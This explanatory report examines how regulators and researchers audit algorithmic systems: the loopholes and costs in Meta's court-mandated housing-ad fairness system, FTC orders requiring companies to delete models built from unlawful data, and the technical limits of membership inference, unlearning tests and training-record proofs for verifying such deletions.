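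Journalists also found ads that bypassed the new portal. In November 2019, ProPublica bought dozens of housing and job ads without declaring them as such, and Meta's software let most of them through, including some with the words "Rent this home". Osborne said Meta had not monitored such purchases tightly until December 4, and its protections would have caught the ads after that date. But The Markup's *Does Facebook Still Sell Discriminatory Ads* (2020) described a job ad from May 2020 that excluded people over 54 and targeted users with an "African American multicultural affinity". Meta removed the ad but would not say how it had got through.

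Meta did not have to publish its research on bias, and in August 2020 The Markup reported that researchers and activists were frustrated that they had seen no findings. Advertisers could still use the modified tool for housing ads until the 2022 decree ended that use.

### What the 2022 terms allow

Sapiezynski and colleagues had also targeted job ads at an audience roughly balanced between men and women. The people who saw an ad for supermarket jobs were 72% women, and those who saw one for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66% men. Meta's delivery algorithm produced that skew after the audience had been chosen, so no change to the audience tool could remove it. The 2022 decree addressed delivery directly by limiting how skewed the results could be.

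Imana and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Southern California, first examined the decree's terms and found three ways to meet the targets without improving anyone's access to housing ads.

Variance under the decree is based on impressions, not the number of people who see an ad. If Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives half of the 200 impressions. With an evenly split eligible audience, the variance is zero. If it were based on people, the audience would be 99% male and the variance would be 49%. Nobody has shown that Meta's system does anything this extreme, but ads delivered this way would still meet the targets.

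The decree also gives every ad equal weight. Its strictest target for race at the 10% threshold is 81% of ads, so the other 19% can miss the threshold, and these could be the largest campaigns. Imana and colleagues tested the possible effect on a sample of about 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta's platforms in the US in 2024, because Meta publishes data on the spending and audiences of such ads. Exempting the largest 19% of these ads would exempt 78.9% of their 1.3 billion impressions. At the 5% threshold, where the corresponding target is 61%, exempting the largest 39% would exempt 90.3%.

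This calculation shows what the terms permit if housing ads vary in size as political ads do. It does not show that Meta exempted large campaigns, and the researchers describe the VRS as running on every ad that an advertiser declares as housing. The official results offer a little evidence that Meta did not neglect large ads. For mid-2024, Guidehouse reported that 85.5% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions had a race variance within 10%, compared with 83.8% of all those with at least 300. If Meta were neglecting large ads, the first figure might be lower than the second. However, chance pushes small ads over the limit more often, and an ad with 1,001 impressions is not a large campaign. Guidehouse had each ad's impression counts, so it could have settled the question by sorting its table by size.

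Finally, Meta can satisfy the decree by showing an ad to fewer people. If an apartment ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, cutting the number of men to 400 balances the audience without showing the ad to any more women. Researchers call this leveling down. The decree does not prohibit reducing an ad's total audience.

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a summary of the study for lawyers and enforcement agencies, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that the VRS doesn't address discrimination against combinations of groups. Suppose half of an ad's impressions go to Black women and half to White men. If the eligible audience is evenly split by sex and between the two races, the variance is zero on both measures, even though no Black men or White women saw the ad.

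### Running the same ad twice

To test the system itself, the researchers adapted a method called paired-ad testing. In its usual form, a tester runs two different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. The time of day, the mix of people online and rival advertisers should affect both ads alike, so a difference in who sees them points to the platform's algorithm.

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) used pairs of this kind to compare for-profit colleges, whose students are more often Black, with public ones. Meta showed the for-profit colleges' ads to relatively more Black users, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs. Neither the decree nor Meta's voluntary extension of the VRS covered education, so Guidehouse would have had no reason to check for this difference.

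For the 2025 study, the researchers ran two identical copies of each ad and declared only one as a housing ad. They inferred from public statements that this declaration would switch the VRS on. They couldn't use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to declare those and may reject ads that break the rule. Instead they used six other ads, for golf, two universities, insurance, a financial product and a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women.

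A weakness of this design is that it measures everything the housing label changes about delivery, and only Meta knows whether that includes anything besides the VRS. The test of the housing system also included no housing ads.

Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average, well above the decree's minimum of 300. Each target list contained 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The two copies went to different lists so that they would not bid against each other for the same people. With different lists, the researchers could not control for rival advertisers wanting one list more than the other, so they repeated each test on three sets of voters to reduce that risk. Testing six ads for two characteristics (sex and race) on three sets of voters took 36 pairs of copies, which cost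 at most $1,440 in advertising.

Meta tells advertisers where their ads were seen but not the race of the people who saw them. For the race tests, the researchers therefore selected Black voters from one group of North Carolina's media markets and White voters from the others. They counted each impression in the first group of markets as seen by a Black viewer. Earlier studies repeated every test with the markets swapped, in case location affected delivery. This study did not, to save money and because earlier work had found that swapping made little difference.

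The VRS did what the decree required. Race variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. Sex variance needed less reduction because it was under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs even without the system.

The researchers couldn't see the eligible ratios that Meta uses, so they estimated the baseline for these figures from the average audience of all the VRS ads, which was 42% Black and 58% White, and 45% men and 55% women. This method is partly circular, because ads that resemble one another will always be close to their own average, even if all of them are off target. But the estimate is similar to the audience that Meta matched from the researchers' uploaded lists. The lists were evenly split, but Meta found accounts for more of the White voters and more of the women, so the matched audience was about 43% Black and 45% male.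 The estimated baseline is therefore probably close, although Meta's real one also depends on how many ads each person saw in the previous month.

The result also bears on the accuracy of Meta's race estimates, which Guidehouse could not check. North Carolina's voter file records self-reported race, and in this small test, a system that relied on Meta's estimates also balanced the audience by self-reported race. The test covered only Black and White voters, so it provides no evidence about Hispanic users, one of the groups in the decree's race targets.

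### Fewer people for the same money

With the VRS on, the same ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, because both copies of each ad had the same $20 to spend. The likely cause is the bidding, since the budget runs out sooner if the users that the VRS seeks out cost more to win.

Nobody could have learned this from the compliance reports, because Meta's table for Guidehouse contained no prices and counted impressions instead of people.

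A 10% loss of reach might be a fair price if the group that had been missing out gained from it. Imana and colleagues looked at this for the hair-product ad, which they expected to skew most toward Black women. In four of its six pairs, both groups saw less of the ad with the VRS on. In a fifth, one group lost heavily and the other didn't make up the difference. That is leveling down in practice, though for one deliberately skewed ad and on tiny budgets. Housing ads may need less correction and therefore cost less to correct. (The version first published at a 2025 conference contained miscalculated figures for men. The researchers corrected them and said that their conclusions still held.)

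They then tested whether fairness had to cost this much. They compared one $20 campaign with the VRS to four $5 campaigns aimed separately at Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In another 36 comparisons, the split campaigns nearly always reached more people in every group. A landlord couldn't run campaigns this way, because Meta doesn't let advertisers target by race, but Meta could split budgets itself using the estimates it already makes. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, and dividing a budget among many overlapping groups would get complicated. The researchers presented the split campaigns as evidence that the extra cost came from Meta's design, not as a finished replacement.

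### The voluntary version for job and credit ads

Meta extended the VRS to job and credit ads voluntarily, without agreed targets, an outside reviewer or a judge's oversight. In a technical post, Meta (2023) nevertheless stated the same goal for all three kinds of ad. The two versions allow a rare comparison between a required change and a voluntary one at the same company.

Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label, on three different audiences:

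| Label on the ad | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit (voluntary VRS) | 55–60% |
| Housing (VRS under the decree) | 43–44% |

The job and credit versions were still 13 to 18 points away from the estimated baseline of 42%, while the housing version was within 2 points. All of the job and credit ads remained above 10% variance, the decree's looser threshold. The voluntary VRS may have had some effect, since the range is lower with it than without it, but most of the skew remained.

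This was a very small test, with one ad, one state and three audiences, and the ad was not for a job or a loan. Meta may have set a looser limit for these categories, or its system may handle a hair-product ad with an employment label badly for some unrelated reason, and an outsider can't tell which. Meta also never published a target for job or credit ads, so the result doesn't breach one. But it does undermine the assumption that the system would perform the same way when extended to new kinds of ads. The researchers concluded that Meta should publish its targets for these ads if it wants recognition for extending the system to them. A larger repeat with real job ads would be worth doing, because this is the study's most important result and has the least data behind it.

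### Proposed repairs

Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have replied publicly to the study. When the department announced the targets in January 2023, Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke said the department would make sure the VRS "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery" of ads, but the targets it had just agreed to were far more modest.

Several of the fixes that Imana and colleagues propose would require little more than changing the calculations. The variance measure could count people instead of impressions. Coverage targets could apply separately to small, medium and large campaigns, so that Meta couldn't meet them with small ads alone. The reviewer could report the size and spending of the ads that miss the targets. A rule against the VRS reducing an ad's total impressions would limit leveling down, but it would force Meta to absorb some of the cost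 or find a cheaper method.

They also want reviewers to have more access, including ways to run experiments and see the auction scores that decide which ad wins. They write that Guidehouse had no means of getting privileged access to Meta's internal data. That fairly describes how Guidehouse worked, but its narrow task probably limited it more than any lack of power to request data. A reviewer whose only job is to confirm coverage has little reason to ask for data on prices or reach.

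The privacy noise that Meta adds to its race counts is another obstacle. If an outside test disagreed with Meta's figures, Meta could attribute the gap to noise, and outsiders don't know how much noise there is. The researchers say that Meta had not disclosed the main privacy setting even to the reviewer, although Guidehouse wrote in October 2024 that the unpublished agreement on targets defines the noise parameters. They also question the need for so much secrecy, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can use a public formula to make the same estimate of race. They suggest that future settlements require independent certification that the company has added the noise correctly.

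Guidehouse could also have run paired ads, which don't require Meta's internal data. It could then have asked Meta for the true eligible ratio for each test ad, the one figure the researchers had to estimate.

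## How do regulators check that a model has been deleted?

Guidehouse could apply a formula to a table of ads. A regulator that orders a company to delete a model has no comparable test, because a successful deletion leaves nothing to measure. The FTC has dealt with this mainly by requiring the company to swear that it has deleted the model.

The FTC began ordering companies to delete models because a trained model still works after the unlawfully collected data behind it is deleted. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, and two coauthors argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it, in a passage quoted in *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022). According to JOLT Digest, Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the 2021 order against the photo app company Everalbum an "important course correction"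 after earlier cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but both kept their algorithms.

### The orders from 2019 to 2024

Cambridge Analytica was an odd first target because it had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the FTC's complaint (Benton Institute, *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*). The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave the company ten days from the effective date to delete the Facebook data and any work product that "originated, in whole or in part," from it. The company had to confirm the deletion under oath within thirty days. It also had to provide a sworn list of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it.

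The FTC could copy any of Cambridge Analytica's files and computer equipment that held information about the company's role and assets, and could demand the passwords. These powers were strong, but the company had stopped responding. The FTC had also reached settlements with two people involved, Alexander Nix and Aleksandr Kogan, that required them to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

Everalbum was still in business. It ran Ever, a photo storage app, and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled them about this, and the agency's 2021 order became the template for later ones. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW and its children's app, Kurbo, had to delete models built with children's data. WW also paid $1.5 million, according to JD Supra's *No Time to Weight and Watch*.

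The FTC brought three more cases in May 2023. The school platform Edmodo had to delete models built with children's data that it had collected without permission from a parent or school. Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, had to delete models derived from customer videos that it had unlawfully reviewed. The order over the voice assistant Alexa barred Amazon from creating or improving models with recordings that customers had asked it to delete.

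The case against Rite Aid, filed in December 2023, was different because the alleged harm came from using an AI system rather than building one. Rite Aid had used another company's face-recognition system in its stores. The order required it to delete the data it had collected or used with the system, along with any models derived from that data. Lee points out that those models may not include the one that did the harm. Rite Aid could therefore comply fully while its supplier went on selling the original system.

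### What the definition covers

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum requires the company to delete its "Affected Work Product", meaning every model or algorithm it built, "in whole or in part", with biometric information from Ever's users. The Kurbo and Edmodo orders use nearly the same words for children's information. The phrase "in part" makes the definition so broad that a company must delete a model trained on ten million photos even if only one of them came from Ever.

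The definition is less clear about models and data that are one step removed from the photos:

- Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new data. The new version starts from the old one's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned, so a company would struggle to argue that Ever photos played no part in developing it. The definition probably covers fine-tuned versions, but the company has to find them all.
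- Distillation trains a new model to imitate an old one's outputs. The new model may never have processed an Ever photo. The FTC could argue that the company still used the photos indirectly, and the company could reply that it used only the old model. The wording allows either reading.
- Features are the numbers that a system extracts from an image. The Everalbum order deals with one kind separately, under the name "face embeddings", and requires deletion only if the user has not consented to them. The Edmodo order has no such clause.
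- Customers may hold copies of a model on their own machines. The Everalbum order binds the company, its successors, and people who act in concert with it after receiving notice of the order. It does not tell the company to recall copies, or even to list who has them. Rite Aid had to ask third parties to delete the data it had shared and any models derived from it, but a request doesn't oblige them to do so.

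Neither the Everalbum order nor the Edmodo order defines "delete or destroy", so it is unclear how they apply to backups. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment & Other Relief*, from a 2025 case against the toy maker Apitor, does define "Delete". Under the federal children's privacy rule, a company has deleted personal information once it no longer keeps the information in retrievable form and can't retrieve it in the normal course of business. That test is hard to apply to a model, which, unlike a database, has no separate record for each child.

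All of this assumes that the company kept good enough records to know which data went into which model.

### The procedure, step by step

The Everalbum order sets out a sequence that later orders largely repeat:

1. The company deletes the material. It had 30 days for the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and 90 days for face embeddings and models.
2. It confirms each deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury. If the law requires it to keep something, for example as evidence in another lawsuit, it must describe what it is keeping and why. Once that duty ends, it has 30 days to confirm that it has deleted this material too.
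3. One year after the order, it files a sworn compliance report that explains "in detail whether and how" it has complied with each provision.
4. For ten years it creates the records needed to demonstrate compliance, and it keeps each one for five years.
5. The FTC can demand further sworn reports and records on ten days' notice, interview staff who agree to talk, and pose as a customer.

The order lasts at least twenty years but doesn't provide for an outside reviewer. The record-keeping rule also allowed Everalbum to discard a record from August 2021 in August 2026, although the order runs until at least 2041.

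The Edmodo order, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), gives the government more power to investigate. The government can require Edmodo to appear for depositions and, without asking the judge first, use the ordinary rules for gathering evidence in federal lawsuits, including Rule 34, which lets a party inspect, test and sample electronic files. The FTC could therefore send an expert to examine Edmodo's servers, but a sworn statement that everything has been deleted is unlikely to give it a reason to spend the money.

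The FTC also asked for much less detail about models than about data. Edmodo had to explain in a sworn statement how it sought permission to keep children's data, and how many accounts gave permission, refused or didn't reply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) describes a similar account-by-account duty for Kurbo. For models, Edmodo only had to confirm that it had deleted "any" that fell under the definition. A company that never had any such models could truthfully say the same, so the FTC couldn't tell from the statement how many models, if any, had been deleted.

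A more useful statement would list every model trained on the data, the versions built from each, where copies were stored, and who deleted them. An investigator could then check the list against computing bills, backup logs and old product releases. The general duty to keep compliance records might cover such a list, but neither order specifically requires one.

The Edmodo order treats statements about finances more strictly than statements about deleting models. The U.S. Department of Justice suspended a $6 million penalty because Edmodo could not afford to pay it. If a court finds that Edmodo hid a significant asset, Edmodo must pay the full amount immediately. A false statement about deleting models could lead to a contempt finding or a perjury charge, but it would not make the $6 million due.

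### Paravision's compliance report

Everalbum changed its name to Paravision, dropped its photo app and continued to sell face recognition to businesses and governments. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to make public the company's report on its compliance with the deletion order, and the FTC agreed, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

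Paravision's chief executive, Doug Aley, signed the report under penalty of perjury on May 5, 2022. After reprinting the order's deletion requirements, Paravision responds in a single sentence that it submitted its written statements on time, "confirming it deleted the data required" under all three clauses, including the one about models. The report includes more than thirty signed forms from staff acknowledging that they received the order, but it doesn't include the written statements. It also doesn't name a model, give a date of deletion, or explain how anyone searched for copies.

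Elsewhere in the report, Paravision makes the more informative claim that the technology it sells "was not trained on" information collected through Ever. It lists its data sources as public datasets, employees who consented in writing, and suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area whose contracts require them to obtain consent. The claim covers only products on sale, not research models or archived copies, and a model distilled from one trained on Ever data might also satisfy it.

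The report also wrongly states that the app closed about nine months before the order. The app closed on September 30, 2020, and the order is dated May 7, 2021, just over seven months later. This small error has no bearing on the deletion, but it shows that an executive can swear to a document that nobody has checked line by line.

None of this suggests that Paravision kept its models. Aley took a personal legal risk by signing. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms by the time the order became final. The earlier sworn statements may have been more detailed, and the FTC may have asked further questions in private. But neither the order nor the report mentions an independent check, so the public evidence for the deletion is the company's own statements.

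### Deletion without an order

A more recent case produced even less evidence. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave 3 million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which some OkCupid executives had invested, and Clarifai trained face-recognition models on them. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner in March 2026. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars the two companies from misrepresenting their privacy practices but doesn't require anyone to delete anything. Clarifai was not a party, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

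Some Democrats in Congress criticized the settlement as too weak. Clarifai then certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos, and nine days later it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai did not reply when Reuters asked how many models there had been and how long they had been in use (*AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026). If the statement to Trahan's office were false, the FTC would have no deletion order to enforce. Even if it is true, Clarifai had up to twelve years to benefit from the models.

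The FTC may be moving away from deletion orders. On the day it announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was among the remedies "viewed as the more extreme measures", though all options remained available (Law360, *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*). The agency still polices how long companies keep data. In June 2026 it gave final approval to an order against Illuminate Education, a school-software company whose security failures allegedly exposed the data of more than 10 million students. Alston & Bird (2026) read the case as a sign that data retention is now an enforcement priority.

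### Pirated books and the models trained on them

A deletion requirement can also cover only the data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI developer Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training models on the books was lawful as fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The parties then settled for $1.5 billion. Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model.

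Requiring Anthropic to delete the pirated books but not the models trained on them follows from the ruling, since the judge had found the library unlawful but not the training. It also makes compliance easier to check. Every digital file has a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and identical files have identical hashes. An inspector with a list of hashes for the pirated books could search Anthropic's storage for exact matches, but would miss a book that someone had converted to another format. Hashes can't show whether a model was trained on the books, and statistical tests for traces of particular data in a model are much less certain than hash matching.

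### Is deletion proportionate, and can anyone enforce it?

Hutson and Winters want regulators to order deletion more often. Their best argument is that a large company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but has good reason to track where its data comes from if it could lose a core product over one unlawful source. They accept that the remedy is blunt and consider this a strength, because the harms of unlawfully collected data are layered and hard to trace. They also acknowledge that the remedy is easy to trigger. A privacy policy that doesn't tell users about training could be enough to put a model at risk.

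Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, objects in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that the punishment may bear no relation to the wrong. Under the usual clause, deletion doesn't depend on how much the unlawful data contributed, so a developer that trained a model on a billion documents, a hundred of them unlawfully obtained, could lose the whole model even if it would have worked just as well without them. Wilf-Townsend would keep the remedy but have courts weigh how culpable the company was, how much each side would suffer, and whether a narrower order would be enough.

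Lee objects that deletion often hurts the wrong people. Many companies may build on a single model, so destroying it can harm customers who did nothing unlawful, while the company that broke the law may lose little. Paravision seems to fit the second point. A year after the order, it was selling face recognition products that it said ranked among the best in the world, and it had trained them on other data. Replacing its old models may still have been expensive, which would support Hutson and Winters, but the report contains no figures.

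Wilf-Townsend's objection is strongest for large general-purpose models, which are trained on data from a huge number of sources. It is weaker for a company like Everalbum, which built its face recognition partly on photos its customers had given it to store.

The argument from incentives also depends on the chance of getting caught. The maximum FTC penalty for a single violation that continues for a year is about $19.4 million. If a company thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught, the expected penalty for hiding a model is just under $1 million, and a commercially important model can be worth far more. The executive who signs the statement also risks a perjury charge. For a large company, that personal risk probably deters more than the fine, but only if the executive knows about the hidden copy.

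More proportionate orders would be harder to check. If a company has to delete an entire model, one surviving copy proves a violation. A narrower order might let the company keep the model and remove only the influence of the unlawful data through machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. The company could lawfully keep running the model, so an investigator would have to establish whether the data still influenced the model.

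## Can a test show that a model no longer depends on forbidden data?

A company that says it has removed unlawful data from a model may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

- The files are gone. An inspector can check this by searching the company's storage, but the result has no bearing on the model. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* required no more than this.
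- The company retrained the model without the data. It discarded the old weights, took the forbidden files out of the training set and started again, which researchers call exact unlearning. The evidence is a trustworthy record of the new training run. A company under an FTC deletion order has to do this if it wants a replacement model.
- The model behaves as if the company had retrained it. Here the company only adjusts the existing weights, because retraining is expensive. To support this claim, it needs a comparison with a model that never had the data.

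The third claim has an exact definition. Training involves chance, such as the order of the data, so retraining many times would produce a range of slightly different models. Let A be the training procedure, D all the data, U the forbidden part and M the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if

M(A(D), D, U) ~ A(D without U)

where ~ means that both sides produce any given model with the same probability. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) sets out this definition and notes that nobody can generally audit it, since the retrained models on the right-hand side don't exist.

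### How membership inference works

Testers usually look for traces of particular data through membership inference, which Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced. For a language model, the simplest version has three steps:

1. Score the document. The model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of one). The score, called the loss, is the average of −ln(probability). Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a loss of 1.04. Four at 0.9 have a loss of 0.11. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on.
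2. Set a threshold. The tester scores, for example, 1,000 documents that the model certainly never saw, and finds the loss that only ten of them fall below.
3. Decide. The tester flags any suspect document below the threshold as training data. Ten of the 1,000 unseen documents would also have been flagged, so the false-positive rate is 1%.

A low loss can also mean that a text is predictable, so better tests subtract the loss of a second model that didn't train on the document. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, set up a test with an almost ideal second model. They repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and swapped in new documents, choosing one at random from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The second model was the developer's own run, which used the same data apart from the swapped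 documents.

Even with this advantage, their main test caught only 3.8% of documents that appeared once in the training data, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose an inspector screens 100,000 documents, 200 of which were in the training data once. The test would correctly flag about eight of those 200 and wrongly flag about 998 others.

Collections are much easier to detect than single documents, which should encourage regulators, because unlawful data usually comes as a collection, often with duplicates. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the set, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needed 14 pairs when the comparison model had been trained on the same data in a different random order, and 87 when the only comparison available was the public version from before that training stage. The test began to catch most individual papers once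 the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times.

But the result depends on having similar documents that are known not to have been in the training set. Training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting other scientific papers it had never seen. This general improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra improvement from training on a particular paper. Without similar unseen documents for comparison, a tester could easily mistake a model trained on lawful papers for one trained on forbidden ones.

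Tests without a comparison model do worse. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 tests on carefully matched texts. The best reached an average AUC of 0.68, meaning it ranked a random training text above a random unseen one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of that success came from curated math problems, which were far easier to detect than other data.

### Why a membership test makes poor proof

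*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference tests are unsound evidence that a model was trained on a particular document. A claimant has to show that a positive result would be unlikely if the model had not trained on that document. Measuring this false-positive rate properly means training many models without the document and counting how often the test flags it anyway. An outsider lacks the developer's training set, methods and money to do this.

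The example above set its threshold using other documents as a substitute for this measurement. Zhang and colleagues think every such substitute fails. Articles published after the model's training differ from earlier ones in topic and style, so a test may detect when an article was written instead of whether the model trained on it. Unpublished drafts may avoid that problem, but publishing a text changes what other people write on the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", because so many people have written about Harry Potter.

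Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag records that closely resemble the training data but were not in it. A company could demonstrate this in court to discredit an auditor.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The first is a canary, a random string that a publisher hides in a web page. If the publisher picks the string at random from a set of N, and the model's loss on it is among the k lowest, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. The random choice makes a comparison model unnecessary. The second is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The third is getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. Canaries and watermarks only help owners who planted them before the developer collected the data, which rules out most people whose photos ended up in a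 face-recognition system.

A court is in a better position than an outside claimant, because it can order the developer to train a comparison model. Banaei and colleagues' results suggest that one good comparison model would help a lot in testing for a collection of data. However, a developer that has trained a clean model at full scale could replace the old one with it. The comparison makes most sense if the forbidden data entered late in training, because the developer then has to repeat only the last stage.

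Zhang and colleagues ask whether a test can show that a model trained on some data, but a company under a deletion order wants to show that its model doesn't depend on the data. A test that misses 96% of single documents can't establish that. Failing to extract a passage is also weak evidence, because a different prompt might have worked.

### Why passing an unlearning test is weak evidence

Researchers typically test machine unlearning by questioning the model about the target material before and after, and checking that it has kept its other abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) used three standard benchmarks: TOFU (invented biographies), MUSE (news and books) and WMDP (hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity). Across 12 unlearning methods, it found that models with similar forgetting scores could have changed very differently inside.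 The paper concluded that behavior alone may not establish that unlearning worked.

They also distinguish between removing the influence of particular data and removing a whole subject. Deletion orders concern particular data. A model could describe the plot of a pirated novel using what it lawfully learned from reviews, so asking it about the plot wouldn't show whether it still depends on the pirated copy.

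A model can quickly regain knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions in WMDP fell from 64.8% to 38.9% after unlearning. Fine-tuning on a small set of other examples from the same field raised it to 61.0% within 25 steps. A newer method slowed the recovery, but the score still reached 58.4% after 100 steps.

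Some of that recovery could be new learning, since the examples covered the same field. New learning is a less likely explanation for a result in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), where fine-tuning on harmless text with the same sentence patterns but different names brought back forgotten answers that the new text didn't contain.

The natural control is a model retrained without the data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned models on the data they were supposed to have forgotten. Its method resisted relearning better than older ones, but not as well as retraining did. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reduced recovery of forgotten information but did not eliminate it. *REBEL* (2026) lists robust evaluation and meaningful guarantees as open problems.

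All these experiments assume that the people doing the unlearning are honest. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest provider can pass existing checks while keeping the information it claims to have removed.

Inspecting the weights doesn't solve the problem either. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that different datasets can produce the same weights. Each training step averages the changes computed from a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose a model has one weight, which moves by the average of the numbers in each batch. A batch of 2 and 4 moves it by 3, and so does a batch of 1 and 5, so nobody can tell from the final weight which batch the developer used. Thudi and colleagues concluded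 that the only auditable evidence a company can offer is evidence of the procedure it followed.

### What a record of training adds

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term Proof-of-Training-Data for any protocol that lets a developer convince a checker of which data produced a set of weights. The developer typically logs the data in each batch, the settings and the random seeds, and regularly saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. The checker loads a checkpoint, reruns the steps that follow and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out, so the checker reruns only some segments.

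The developer has to seal the log before learning which segments the checker will choose. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the chance of catching a false log. If k of N steps are false and the checker tests s steps at random, then

P(detection) = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and ten checks, the chance is 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. Random checks are therefore poor at catching one hidden batch but good at catching a large hidden dataset. If 1% of the steps in a long run are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of hitting at least one.

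Even a perfectly correct rerun may not match the original bit for bit, as *Hawkeye* (2026) notes. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. A checker who allows for these small differences gives a cheat some room to pass off one batch of data as another. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that the known ways of substituting batches left errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger than normal hardware noise, so a checker with a tight tolerance would notice them. Thudi and colleagues' point still holds for someone who has only the weights, but it is much less of a problem for someone who can rerun the training from the log.

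The most complete demonstration removes the tolerance. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a language model on 400 billion tokens, using software that fixes the order of every addition. They published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit.

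A company that won't show an inspector its weights or data could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Proving an entire training run this way is far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving OPEN-1B's training steps would take more than two years, and each step involves a much larger model. Fine-tuning is more manageable because only a small add-on to the model changes. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that the fine-tuning steps were correct, which takes under 600 seconds per training example according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). Checking such proofs is fast. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop verified the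 proof for a full fine-tuning run in about 0.2 seconds.

Liang and colleagues avoid the burden of proving how a model was trained by testing only the finished model. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves what loss the model has on them. An auditor could use this method to run a membership test on a model whose weights stay secret, and know that the developer hadn't swapped or adjusted the model for the test. The membership test would still have all the weaknesses described above.

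| Method | What a successful check establishes | Largest demonstration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
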